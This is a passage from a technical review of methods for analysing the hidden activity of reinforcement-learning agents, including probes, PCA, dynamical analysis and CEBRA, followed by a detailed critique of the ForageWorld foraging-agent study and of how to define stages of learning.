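Holding back test data does not necessarily help. The table gives the share of simulations in which neurons unrelated to the variable still improved predictions on held-back data. The "switching" variable alternated between two values, and the "continuous" one drifted as the neurons did.

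| How Harris split the trials | Switching variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| Into consecutive blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Training only on earlier blocks | 1% | 61% |

Random splitting fails because almost every test trial is next to a training trial with nearly the same values. Harris argues that a correlation between two time series means a relationship that holds with the same weights each time the whole experiment is repeated. For an agent, a repeat is an episode, so the analyst should train the probe on some whole episodes and test it on others. If a unit's activity happened to drift with the battery level in one episode, it will probably drift differently in the next, and the probe will fail there.

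Splitting the data by whole episodes does not remove trends that recur in every episode. The battery always runs down, so a probe could predict its level in new episodes from any unit whose activity rises steadily with time. Harris's session permutation method addresses this by pairing the neural activity from each session with the behaviour from another. If hidden activity from episode 1 predicts the battery level in episode 7 as well as it predicts the level in episode 1, the probe has picked up only the shared trend. The method needs at least five sessions.

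Randomising the variable is better still, and is easy in a simulator. The analyst could make the battery drain at a random rate that changes several times an episode. She would then generate many alternative battery histories by the same rules, refit the probe to each, and check whether it predicts the real history better than the alternatives. Harris calls these alternative histories pseudosessions, and found this method the most reliable of the ten he compared. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) used pseudosessions to test which neurons responded to the side on which a stimulus appeared.

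Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained their decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%. This split is closest to the third row of Harris's table, and it is risky for a variable as continuous as position. But the same analysis did no better than chance on the foragers trained without the position objective, which moved in much the same way. Accidental drift should have helped the decoder in both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

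Spurious correlations are a worse problem when an analyst compares checkpoints. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, warn that any variable connected with gradual learning changes slowly. Return, probe scores and weight size may all rise over a training run, so any two will correlate across 20 checkpoints of that run. The independent repeats are therefore training runs with different seeds, not checkpoints.

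### Principal components

Unlike probes, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main patterns in the activity without requiring the analyst to choose a variable in advance. It finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to that, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

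If two units each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 3 and 1. The first component, along which both units rise and fall together, therefore accounts for 75% of the variance, and the second, along which one rises as the other falls, accounts for 25%. With hundreds of units, analysts often plot the first two or three components and hope that they capture most of the activity.

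The first two principal components sometimes capture only a minority of the variance. Malik, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting Using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents*, applied PCA to one-second stretches of a simulated fish's movement. The first two components accounted for 17% of the variance each, so a two-dimensional plot of them leaves out about two thirds. A plot of hidden activity can mislead in the same way, because states that are far apart in the full space can fall on the same point. The components with the most variance also aren't necessarily the most important, since a direction with little variance may determine the action.

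### Fixed points, cycles and disturbances

PCA treats hidden states as an unordered set of points, but a recurrent network computes each state from the previous one. In a dynamical analysis, researchers study the rule that takes one state to the next and where the activity ends up if the network runs for a long time.

Suppose a network has one unit, whose activity h follows the rule hₜ₊₁ = 0.5hₜ + 1. If h is 2, it stays at 2, which makes 2 a fixed point. If something pushes h to 2.1, the next values are 2.05 and 2.025. The disturbance halves at each step, so the fixed point is stable. With the rule hₜ₊₁ = 1.5hₜ − 1, 2 is still a fixed point, but it is unstable because a disturbance grows by half at each step. A stable fixed point can serve as a memory, since the activity stays there after the input that brought it there has gone.

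A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the activity repeats. If the cycle is stable, the activity returns to it after a small disturbance. Quasi-periodic activity also oscillates, but it combines rhythms whose frequencies have an irrational ratio, so it never repeats exactly.

Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, compared recurrent networks that had learned the same task either from reward, using PPO, or from correct answers, using supervised learning. On each trial, a network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to judge. After training, the team held the signals constant for a long time and observed where the activity settled. In the supervised networks, the activity nearly always settled at a fixed point. In the networks trained by reward, it often became quasi-periodic, especially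 when the signals were ambiguous, and more often when the initial weights came from a wider range.

The team also tracked how the reward-trained networks changed during training. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, then rose as two stable fixed points appeared, one for each choice. In a partly trained network, the activity for opposite signals had begun to move apart before the two fixed points had fully separated.

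### Loops in trained agents

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed agents that moved around an environment, whereas the networks in the previous study only judged signals. Some agents navigated random mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, observing only the 3 × 3 cells around them. Others played games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, using images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each trial consisted of several episodes in the same maze or level. When an agent reached the goal, it went back to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use information from earlier episodes.

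The team varied the training method and the network to see whether the results depended on them. Besides PPO, they used evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the weights and shift the weights towards the changes that worked best. The networks were plain recurrent networks (RNNs), gated recurrent units (GRUs) and Mamba, a more recent design for processing long sequences. GRUs have learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state to keep.

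Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced a closed loop in the PCA plots, episode after episode. In the full hidden space, the state also returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point after each round, so the loops were not an artefact of plotting.

To test whether the loops were stable, Li and colleagues ran each agent twice, with a tiny disturbance in the second run, and tracked the distance δ between the two runs. The distance covered both the hidden state and the state of the environment. They then computed the finite-time Lyapunov indicator, the average rate at which the distance grows or shrinks over K steps:

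λ = 1/(K − 1) × Σ log(δₜ₊ₖ₊₁ / δₜ₊ₖ), summed from k = 0 to K − 1

The terms in between cancel, leaving log(δₜ₊ₖ / δₜ) / (K − 1), where k = K. If a disturbance shrinks to a hundredth of its size over 1,000 steps, the indicator is −4.6 / 999, or about −0.005. A positive value means the runs drift apart.

The team computed it over 1,000 steps for GRU agents in mazes and for GRU and Mamba agents in the game Jumper. The values for trained agents were concentrated below zero, while those for networks with random weights were above it. A negative value would also be consistent with a fixed point, so the case for limit cycles rests on the closed loops and the negative values together. (A related method, which uses the eigenvalues of the agent and environment together, belongs to the discussion of learning stages.)

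Bossfight and Bigfish fitted the pattern less neatly, as a disturbance could send the hidden state on a long detour before it settled. Li and colleagues attribute this to moving enemies and prey, which keep the agent from receiving the same sequence of observations twice.

Given that explanation, the loops may be less surprising, because an agent that follows the same route in every episode receives the same observations in the same order. If its network also shrinks disturbances at every step, a standard theorem guarantees that the hidden state will settle into a repeating cycle. Li and colleagues prove this, but they argue that the resets alone do not explain the result. They started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it a recorded sequence of observations. Many of the resulting cycles would have produced the wrong actions, so they could not have continued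 in the real environment. Only some matched the agent's actual behaviour, and the team found no matching cycles in random networks. The cycles therefore depend on both training and a task that repeatedly returns the agent to the start.

### Matching the loops to behaviour

Comparing the loops for different routes is more informative. Li and colleagues turned each route into a map that was brightest along the path and faded with distance from it, so that similar routes had similar maps. They represented each loop by the average of its hidden states. They then tested whether similar routes had neighbouring loops, using 20,000 routes and loops for each setting.

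They first correlated the distance between two routes' maps with the distance between their loops, across all pairs of routes. The correlation was 0.95 for Mamba agents in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba agents in Jumper and 0.75 for GRU agents in Jumper.

They also used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the hidden-state measures and a weighted sum of the map measures that correlate as strongly as possible:

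ρ = max over u, v of uᵀΣ_XY v / √(uᵀΣ_XX u · vᵀΣ_YY v)

Here u and v are the two sets of weights, Σ_XY is the covariance between hidden states and maps, and Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariances within each. The method then computes further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In the trained agents, the first ten correlations were all above 0.7. Changing the width of the bright paths or the way distance was measured made little difference.

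As a control, the team generated 10,000 sequences of random hidden states, adjusted so that each state would produce the same action as the trained agent. The correlations dropped sharply after the third, so producing the right actions is not enough to create the match. An untrained recurrent network would be a stricter control. The random states contained no trace of past observations, but an untrained network following the same routes would receive different observations on different routes, and its average hidden state might well reflect them. Running that control would show how much of the match comes from training.

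Li and colleagues also altered the hidden states. When they gave an agent only the part of a settled hidden state that correlated with behaviour, its usual search fell from about 250 steps to about 50. This is stronger evidence that the agent uses that part than any correlation would be.

All of these results come from trained policies. The study compares them with random networks, in which disturbances grow instead of shrinking, but not with partly trained ones. It therefore cannot show whether the loops form gradually or suddenly, or whether they appear before the return rises. Li and colleagues suggest studying the course of optimisation in future work. They also expect that tasks without episodes may produce fixed points or chaotic activity instead of loops.

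### Embedding behaviour and activity together

Li and colleagues summarised behaviour and hidden activity separately, then compared the summaries. CEBRA, a method that Schneider, Lee and Mathis introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022; final version 2023), uses both from the start. It trains a neural network to turn each short window of neural activity into a point in a space with a few dimensions, called an embedding.

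The training works by comparison. The analyst picks a moment as a reference, another moment with similar behaviour as a positive example, and several others as negative examples. For the robot, a positive example could be another moment at about the same distance from the charger. Training moves the reference closer to the positive example and away from the negative ones by minimising the average of

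−ψ(x, y₊) + log Σ exp ψ(x, yᵢ)

where ψ measures how similar two points in the embedding are, x is the reference, y₊ the positive example and the yᵢ the negative ones. With one negative example, a similarity of 2 to the positive example and 0 to the negative one gives a loss of −2. The reverse gives a loss of 2.

CEBRA has three modes. An analyst with a hypothesis can choose positive examples by behaviour, one without a hypothesis can choose moments close in time, and a hybrid mode combines the two. Schneider and colleagues tested all three on recordings from rats running back and forth on a 1.6-metre track. The recordings came from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. When CEBRA was given the rats' position and direction, it arranged the activity in a smooth loop that corresponded to a run up the track and back. The time-only mode produced a similar shape without any information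 about the rats' position.

The similarity between the two modes matters because an embedding shaped by position labels could show position simply because those labels were used to make it. The team also trained the method on shuffled labels, and the structure disappeared. A decoder using the original embedding located the rat with a median error of 5.8 cm and an R² of 0.73. With shuffled labels, the error was 44.7 cm and R² was −0.50, which is worse than always guessing the average position. But shuffling also removes the smooth change of position over time, so this control does not address nonsense correlations. A stricter control would pair the activity with labels from another session.

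Analysts can also use CEBRA to compare hypotheses. Labels that combined position and direction led to a lower final loss than either alone, which suggests that the recorded neurons carried information about both. An analyst could do the same with the robot, using distance driven as one label and doors passed as another.

*BRAID* (2025), which presents a rival method, notes that CEBRA processes a limited window of activity at a time and does not learn a rule for how activity evolves. CEBRA also needs a separate decoder to turn the embedding back into behaviour. The missing rule matters less for an artificial agent than for a rat, because the analyst already has the network's exact update rule.

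### The microprocessor objection

All these methods can produce orderly pictures that may explain very little, as the simulated microprocessor described earlier illustrates. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others.

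No transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, although a neuroscientist with comparable results from a brain might report that she had found the *Donkey Kong* transistors. The transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and a game may fail without one of them for reasons that reveal little about what that transistor does. Similarly, removing a hidden unit may ruin the robot's cleaning of carpets even if the unit is not specialised for carpets.

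Jonas and Kording could record everything in their simulated chip, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and could alter it at will. Being able to do the same with an artificial agent therefore does not answer the objection.

Researchers can control what an agent does and how it learned to do it. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling a chip's transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game. This is usually possible with an agent. An analyst can build a corridor where only the number of doors matters, train 20 robots that differ only in their random seeds, and compare each robot with its earlier checkpoints.

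Jonas and Kording also recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. An analyst could write one robot program that counts doors and another that measures distance, and apply her probes and embeddings to both. If the results don't let her tell the two programs apart, she has little reason to trust the same methods on a robot that learned by itself.

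## Behaviour and hidden activity together in a simulated forager

The simulated forager from the previous sections comes from ForageWorld, where an agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues designed it so they could apply behavioural and neural methods to the same agents, and published the results in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) had already combined behavioural and neural evidence on another foraging task. Its recurrent agents learned when to leave one patch of food and travel to the next. They weighed travel time against food much as animals do, and their internal activity resembled recordings from foraging primates. ForageWorld adds predators and competing needs, and its researchers measured how both behaviour and hidden activity changed during training.

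### The arena and the agent

The arena is a grid of 96 × 96 cells, and the agent starts in the middle. At each step it observes the 9 × 11 cells around it (about 1% of the arena), along with its own condition and the items it carries. It eats cows, which appear in scattered patches. Eating depletes a patch, which refills slowly, so an agent that never leaves its first patch will go hungry. Lakes never run dry. Some predators attack at close range and others shoot from a distance, and more appear at night. The agent can also collect materials to make a sword or a pickaxe.

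An episode ends when the agent dies or after 100,000 steps, though the agent rarely survives that long. The next episode uses a new arena, with the food, water and obstacles in different places.

The agent's memory is a GRU with 512 hidden units. The team trained the agent with PPO, running 1,024 arenas in parallel and updating the network after every 64 steps in each arena. Each such round, or iteration, covers 65,536 steps, so the full training of 3 billion steps takes roughly 45,800 iterations.

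The agent is model-free, but the standard version has an auxiliary objective. It must estimate its position relative to its starting point, and the training algorithm penalises its errors:

total loss = PPO loss + 0.025 × (squared error in position)

If positions are measured in cells, an estimate that is 4 cells too far east and 3 cells too far north has a squared error of 4² + 3² = 25, which adds 0.625 to the loss. The simulator uses the true position to compute this penalty, but the agent never observes it. The agent has to keep track of its own movements, as many animals do in what biologists call path integration.

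### The reward formula

At each step, the agent receives

r = 0.1 × (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

where there is one s each for health, food, water and energy. Each s is 1 if the level is above 5, 0 if it is exactly 5 and −1 if it is below 5. Leaving aside levels of exactly 5, the reward depends only on how many levels are low:

| Levels below 5 | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| One | 0.3 |
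| Two | 0.1 |
| Three | −0.1 |
| All four | −0.3 |

A hungry agent and a thirsty agent both receive a reward of 0.3, so the reward does not show which need is unmet. It also does not show how serious the need is, because an agent with a food level of 4 receives the same reward as one with a food level of 1, which is close to starving.

Averaging reward over time loses even more information. An agent that is always hungry but otherwise fine averages 0.3 per step. So does an agent that spends half its time with every need met and the other half both hungry and thirsty, since (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. The total reward over an episode depends on both how well the agent's needs are met and how long it survives. Ignoring discounting and any penalty for dying, an agent that survives 6,000 steps at 0.5 per step gets the same total, 3,000, as one that survives 10,000 steps at 0.3.

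Felix Berg, one of the team, wrote a thesis on a closely related version of the agent, which used an LSTM (another recurrent design) instead of a GRU. *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025) gives the same formula, in which the reward is 0.3 with one level low, 0.1 with two, and negative only with at least three. Berg nevertheless describes the formula as imposing "strong negative feedback" if any level falls below the threshold. An agent that neglects its food and water still receives a small positive reward until it dies, when Berg's version gives it a large penalty.

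Plotting food, water, health and energy separately is an easy solution to this problem and requires no neural analysis. The team recorded all four at every step and tracked food and water, among other measures, over training. The formula is a good reason to look beyond the reward curve, but it doesn't by itself justify the more elaborate methods.

### Searching and returning

A trained agent begins each episode by exploring in loops. It leaves the starting point, comes back, and leaves again in a different direction, going further out each time. Once it has covered much of the arena, it mostly travels directly between food patches it has already found. It still explores occasionally and sometimes finds a new patch or a shortcut.

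Since every arena is new, the direct trips between patches suggest that the agent remembers something about the current arena. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained agents without recurrence, which often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Memory is necessary for doing well in ForageWorld, but this comparison doesn't show what the successful agents remember.

The team had not expected such organised exploration. In a later account, from April 2026, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agents had no incentive to explore beyond the need to survive. This is nearly right, but the PPO loss does include a small bonus for unpredictable actions, which designers add to encourage exploration. The bonus applies to each choice of action and does not favour unvisited places, so it's hard to see how it could produce loops in successive directions on its own.

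The team compared the loops with published tracks of an ant searching for its nest and of bees on their first flights from theirs. Both insects make expanding loops in changing directions around a central point. The comparison is visual, and the team describes the resemblance as qualitative. A stricter test would measure how quickly the loops expand and how far each one turns from the last, then compare the agent and the insects with a simple simulated walker that just returns to its starting point occasionally. If the walker matched the insects as well as the agent did, the resemblance would mean little.

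Two further analyses examined what makes an agent change its movements. The first used decision trees to predict when the agent would switch between the short-, medium- and long-range movement states. The best predictors included its food level, the presence of predators, the number of cows nearby and the error in its position estimate.

In the second, the team trained agents that could not harm predators. These agents moved much like ordinary ones and survived about as long. Ordinary agents must therefore stay safe mostly by avoiding predators rather than fighting them. A reward curve for ordinary agents could not have shown this, because an agent that escapes and an agent that wins a fight may end up equally healthy. Comparing survival times between the two kinds of agent was enough to show it, without recording hidden units.

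### Which patches the agents revisited

To find out how agents choose between known patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 revisitation decisions by five agents. The regression used an agent's past experience at a patch to predict whether the agent would choose that patch.

| Variable | Coefficient | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency of last visit | −0.598 | 0.55 | < 0.001 |
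| Number of cows seen | 0.531 | 1.70 | < 0.001 |
| Error in position estimate | 0.095 | 1.10 | < 0.001 |
| Rate of meeting predators | −0.093 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| Rate of eating | −0.080 | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| Time spent in the patch | −0.064 | 0.94 | 0.032 |
| Rate of drinking | 0.007 | 1.01 | 0.809 |

The standard errors are all close to 0.03, which suggests that the team put the variables on a common scale. If so, one standard deviation more cows in a patch multiplied the odds that the agent chose it by 1.7, other things being equal.

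The team reports that agents preferred patches they had visited more recently. The coefficient for recency is negative, so the variable presumably measures the time since the last visit. The team also reports a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but that coefficient is negative too. Unless higher values of that variable mean shorter stays, the table shows a slight preference for patches where the agent had spent less time. The effect may not be real in either direction, because its p-value is 0.032 and a common correction for testing seven variables would require a value below about 0.007.

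The p-values are probably too small, because the regression treats the 7,978 decisions as independent. Many of them came from the same episode, where the agent chose repeatedly among the same patches. This matters little for the two large effects, whose coefficients are more than 16 times their standard errors, but more for the eating rate and the time spent in the patch.

The regression has no variable for distance. A patch that the agent left recently is usually close by, so the agent may simply be going to the nearest food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents prefer recently visited patches because they remember them more clearly. That may be true, but the regression cannot separate the effect of memory from that of distance. Adding distance as a variable would help, and so would comparing decisions where an old patch was nearby and a recently visited one was further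 away. *ForageWorld* (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract from the same group, lists distance among the patch features studied, so the data for this comparison should exist.

Distance could also affect the result for position error. Small mistakes add up as an agent moves away from the start, so its estimate of its position tends to get worse, and the patches with large errors may be the remote ones. The agent never observes its true position, so it can't measure its error directly. If it really prefers patches where its estimate is poor, it must be responding to something correlated with the error, such as how long it has been since it last saw a familiar place.

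It's also unclear whether all the agents had this preference. The regression gave each agent its own baseline but assumed that each variable had the same effect on all five. A strong preference in two agents and none in the others could produce the same small coefficient as a weak preference in all of them. The 2026 account mentions a preference for uncertain patches only "in some runs", which supports the first possibility.

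The effect of eating makes more sense. Agents were slightly less likely to return to a patch where they had eaten at a high rate, perhaps because they had used up the cows there. Berg found a similar pattern in the LSTM agents and interpreted it as an understanding of depletion. Seeing many cows made a return more likely and eating many made it less likely, as one would expect of an agent that keeps some record of how much food is left.

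Together, the variables predict the agents' choices only moderately well. The average log-likelihood per decision is −5,019.4 / 7,978 = −0.629, compared with −0.693 for a coin toss. A forecaster who was 68% confident in every prediction and right 68% of the time would score about the same. This is good evidence that agents do not choose patches at random, but the variables leave much of their behaviour unexplained.

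The design of the world also made revisits more likely. The team tried limits of 48, 72 and 108 cows and chose 108 because competent agents then balanced leaving patches with returning to them. This is a sensible choice for an experiment about revisiting, but it means that the frequency of revisits in ForageWorld is weak evidence of how often agents would develop this behaviour in other worlds.

### Changes over training

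Berg found that in the first 10,000 iterations, agents learned to sleep first, then to drink and finally to eat. The order reflects the difficulty of each skill. Sleeping takes a single action. Drinking requires the agent to stand next to water and use a general-purpose "do" action. Eating requires it to find a cow, follow it as it moves and hit it three times. Agents learned more advanced skills, such as collecting stone and defeating predators, only after these three.

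Berg also noticed that learning one skill could have little effect on the return. An agent that has learned to eat but not to drink will still die of thirst, so the new skill barely extends its life. The return began to rise consistently once the agent had several basic skills. A reward curve therefore understates the learning of individual skills, but counting how often the agent eats, drinks and sleeps can reveal it.

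Early in training, the GRU agents stayed still near the starting point for long periods, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call a "fishing" strategy. The reward formula may have encouraged this, because an agent that does nothing still earns positive rewards while its food and water run down. Around iteration 20,000, about 44% of the way through training, the agents abruptly began to travel further, both when exploring and when returning to patches. They also balanced food and water better and made tools much more often. Their defence against predators began to improve too, but gradually.

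In the study's abstract, the team promises to reveal structure that would otherwise remain "invisible", but it describes these changes as only partially visible in reward curves. The weaker claim is more plausible. An agent that eats and drinks better will usually live longer and earn more reward, so at least part of the change should raise the return.

Tool-making is the behaviour most likely to change without showing in the reward curve. Making a sword earns no direct reward, and agents that could not harm predators survived about as long as the others. If swords add so little to survival, agents could start making them with hardly any effect on the return. Pickaxes may be more useful, because they let the agent clear stones from its path.

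The team also measured how decisive the agents were. The entropy of the policy, which is high when many actions have similar probabilities, fell during training, so the agents were increasingly committing to particular actions. A second measure, the cross-entropy between the agent's actions and a greedy choice, is harder to interpret. It rose, which the team also interprets as growing confidence. But if the greedy choice is the agent's own most probable action, the cross-entropy is −log π, where π is the probability of that action, and growing confidence would lower it. It would fall from 1.39 to 0.11 as π rose from 0.25 to 0.9. The rise would make more sense if the greedy choice came from a separate rule that the agents gradually abandoned.

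The measurements are too far apart to show clearly how abrupt the main change was. The team logged the agents every 2,048 iterations, or about 22 times during training. If logging started at zero, the two measurements nearest the change were at iterations 18,432 and 20,480. The agents took 134 million steps, or thousands of episodes, between those two measurements. A change that happened in a single update would therefore look the same as one that took 2,000 iterations.

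The order of events within that gap is also unknown. Agents might have started travelling further first and then made more tools because they came across more materials, or the two changes might have had a common cause. Saving checkpoints every 50 iterations between 18,000 and 21,000 would be enough to find out and require only about 60 extra copies of the network per run.

One variant of the agent, which could see only the cells in front of it, gives some idea of what affects the timing. Its view was closer to that of many animals, and it had to move or turn to find out what was around it. These agents searched small areas more densely than the standard agents did, but they also began to explore far from their starting point earlier in training. The data on them cover only the early and middle parts of training, so it isn't clear whether they ended up with a different strategy or reached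 the same one sooner.

### Reading position from the hidden state

The neural part of the study tested whether the hidden state contains the agent's position, and in what form. Position can be relative to the starting point (allocentric) or to the agent (egocentric). If the agent is 10 cells east of the start now and will be 15 cells east of it in 20 steps, its future position is 15 cells east in allocentric terms and 5 cells east in egocentric terms.

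Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate decoder, of the kind described earlier, for each interval into the past or future. The decoders did better than chance on allocentric positions up to 50 to 100 steps before or after the current one, but stayed at chance on egocentric positions, even late in training.

The 2026 account describes the prediction of future positions as highly accurate, but the study found only that it was better than chance, a much lower standard. An agent also cannot move far in a short time, so a good record of its present position already gives a rough idea of where it will be soon. The later discussion of how agents use encoded information covers whether any of these results show planning.

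A single decoder worked in many arenas, even though the food, water and obstacles were in different places in each. The network must therefore encode position in a way that doesn't depend on local landmarks. Every arena has the same size and orientation and the agent always starts in the middle, so a running count of steps east and north would mean the same thing everywhere. The team compares this encoding to the compass-like sense of direction that some insects get from polarised light or the Earth's magnetic field.

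Decoding also improved during training, which the team takes as a sign that the agents' internal representations became more stable and structured. However, young agents stayed near the start for long periods, so some of the improvement could come from agents moving more, with no change in how precisely they encoded their position. Suppose the hidden state always locates the agent to within about 5 cells. If the agent is typically 20 cells from its average position, the decoder will do far better than guessing that average. If the agent stays within 4 cells of the start, guessing the average will be at least as accurate, and the hidden state will seem to contain no information about position.

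The team made one adjustment for behaviour. Agents died sooner early in training, so the team used only steps 1,000 to 6,000 of each episode for this comparison. That makes the recordings similar in length but not in how much ground they cover. A fairer comparison would feed the same recorded observations to both the early and the late network, then decode position from each. This is straightforward in a simulator, although the early network would receive observations from places it would never have reached by itself.

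### Agents without the position objective

The decoders failed on agents trained without the auxiliary objective, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the PPO objective alone did not lead the network to encode position.

This limits the claim that the agents' spatial memory is "emergent". The standard agents encode their position because the training algorithm penalised them for getting it wrong, and the team chose the weight of that penalty, 0.025, partly because it made the network encode position well. It would therefore be misleading to say that knowledge of position arose from the need to find food. However, the team did not train the agents to report past or future positions, and nobody designed the pattern of activity that holds the information. In their 2026 account, the team calls this position objective the one change they made to the agent specifically for this kind of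 task.

The exploration and the revisits are more plausibly emergent, because no part of the loss rewards them directly. The evidence on the objective's role in them is inconsistent. According to the main study, removing the objective had little effect on how agents moved. But Badman and colleagues report that agents with the objective explored more of the environment, and Berg found that they went further from the start and returned more often to places where their position was uncertain. The 2026 account makes the stronger claim that the objective induces complex, animal-like behaviour.

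Differences between the versions may explain some of this. Berg's agents had an LSTM and a smaller view of 7 × 9 cells, and Berg lists a weight of 0.1 for the position objective, four times the weight in the main study. A stronger penalty for losing track of position might well affect behaviour more. Calculating the same measures of distance and coverage for several runs of each version would show whether the objective changes exploration and under what conditions.

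If the main study is right that movement hardly changed, agents could search and return to patches without a position code that a linear decoder can read. They may have used landmarks. The team could not log the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, which they acknowledge prevented them from studying landmarks in detail. Or these networks may have encoded position in a form that a linear decoder misses. Berg chose linear decoders because they are fast and easy to interpret, and suggests trying nonlinear ones. If a nonlinear decoder succeeded on agents trained without the objective, the conclusion would change considerably.

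The team attributes these agents' lower rewards in the largest arenas to their inability to encode position. This is plausible, because knowing its position is more useful to an agent the further it travels. But an extra training target can help a network in other ways, for instance by providing a clear learning signal early on, when rewards provide little information. One could test the team's explanation by giving agents without the objective their true position in each observation. If they then did as well as the standard agents, the missing information would explain the difference. One could also train agents to predict something unrelated to position, such as the time since their last meal, and see whether that helped as much.

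### Pruning and the timing of the change

The team also tested magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero because these usually contribute least to a network's output. Removing 90% of the weights left performance and behaviour much the same, and the decoders read position slightly better from the pruned networks than from the full ones. In Berg's experiments, pruning slightly harmed agents without the position objective but had little effect on those with it.

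Simmons-Edler and colleagues then compared the weights of decoders for past and future positions. The two relied on overlapping groups of hidden units, but the overlap shrank at longer intervals, especially in pruned networks. They interpret this as a division of labour between units. A decoder's weights can be misleading, because a unit with a large weight may contribute little if its activity hardly varies. Berg's thesis uses a better measure, which multiplies the size of the weight by the standard deviation of the unit's activity. By that measure, a unit with a weight of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.4, half as much as a unit with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Berg found that a few units carried most of the information about position, by this measure, in pruned agents with the position objective.

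Pruning also raises a doubt about the behavioural change around iteration 20,000, because the two probably coincided. The published settings list the pruning step as 20,000 without a unit, but Berg describes pruning "after 20,000 epochs", where an epoch is one round of experience from all the parallel arenas, the same as an iteration. If the software instead counted individual weight updates, of which there are 32 per iteration, pruning would have happened at iteration 625. But the team describes pruning as happening in the middle of training, which fits iteration 20,000 far better.

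Whether this affects the result depends on which agents the team pruned, and the published descriptions don't make that clear. Their table of settings for the baseline agent includes pruning, which suggests that the agents whose behaviour changed at iteration 20,000 had lost 90% of their weights at about the same time. But their performance comparison treats pruning as one of several variations, which suggests that the baseline agent was not pruned. Berg uses the pruned agent as the baseline in later comparisons but not in the first one.

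If the team did prune the baseline agents, pruning could have caused the change, or at least set its timing. Removing most of a network's weights at once forces it to adapt, and it might settle on a different strategy. Pruning would also affect the finding that decoding improved during training, because the early recordings came from iteration 10,000, before pruning, and the later ones from after it. Pruned networks are slightly easier to decode, so pruning might explain some of the improvement.

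There are also reasons to think that pruning did not cause the change. The team chose to prune after agents had begun to perform reasonably well but before they stopped improving. If agents tend to improve rapidly at around iteration 20,000, a step chosen this way would fall close to the change without causing it. The agents also got better at several things at once, whereas deleting 90% of a network's weights is more likely to harm performance at first. Agents with a restricted view started exploring further afield sooner than the standard ones, so the timing of at least that part of the change depends on something other than a fixed schedule.

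Comparing the five agents could help show whether pruning caused the change in behaviour. Runs with different random seeds seldom reach a new strategy at exactly the same time, so if all five changed within the same 2,048 iterations, a scheduled event would be the most likely explanation. If they changed at widely different times, pruning could not be the main cause. The most direct test would be to prune some agents at iteration 10,000, some at 30,000 and others not at all, and see whether the timing of the change depends on when they were pruned.

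## What counts as a stage of learning

Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured their foragers too rarely to show how abruptly the strategy changed. Before calling the periods before and after such a change "stages", an analyst has to say what stays constant during a stage and how fast the change between stages must be.

### A definition and three kinds of plateau

A learning stage is a stretch of training in which the agent's strategy or mechanism stays roughly constant, bounded by periods of faster change. To apply this definition, an analyst has to decide what to measure, how much it may vary within a stage, and how long it must stay within that range.

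Suppose the cleaning robot's success rate varies by no more than 0.05 over 10,000 episodes and then rises by 0.4 over the next 500. The rise is at least 160 times as fast as any trend across the earlier episodes, so it is easy to defend a boundary between stages there. If the same rise had taken 40,000 episodes, it might have been only twice as fast as the earlier trend, and dividing the run into stages would be arbitrary. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so a change can be sudden only relative to what came before and after.

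The choice of measure matters most, because a plateau in one quantity can coincide with rapid change in another:

| Plateau in | What stays roughly constant | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Average reward per episode | The robot gets better on floors and worse on carpets |
| Behaviour | What the agent does in each situation | The robot switches from counting doors to tracking distance, in flats where both lead to the same actions |
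| Mechanism | How the network computes its actions | The robot still counts doors but miscounts less often, so its return rises |

Saying that an agent learned in three stages therefore means little until the analyst names the measure used to define them. For stages in the agent's mechanism, that measure could be the accuracy of a probe for a concept, as in the chess and Hex studies in the next section.

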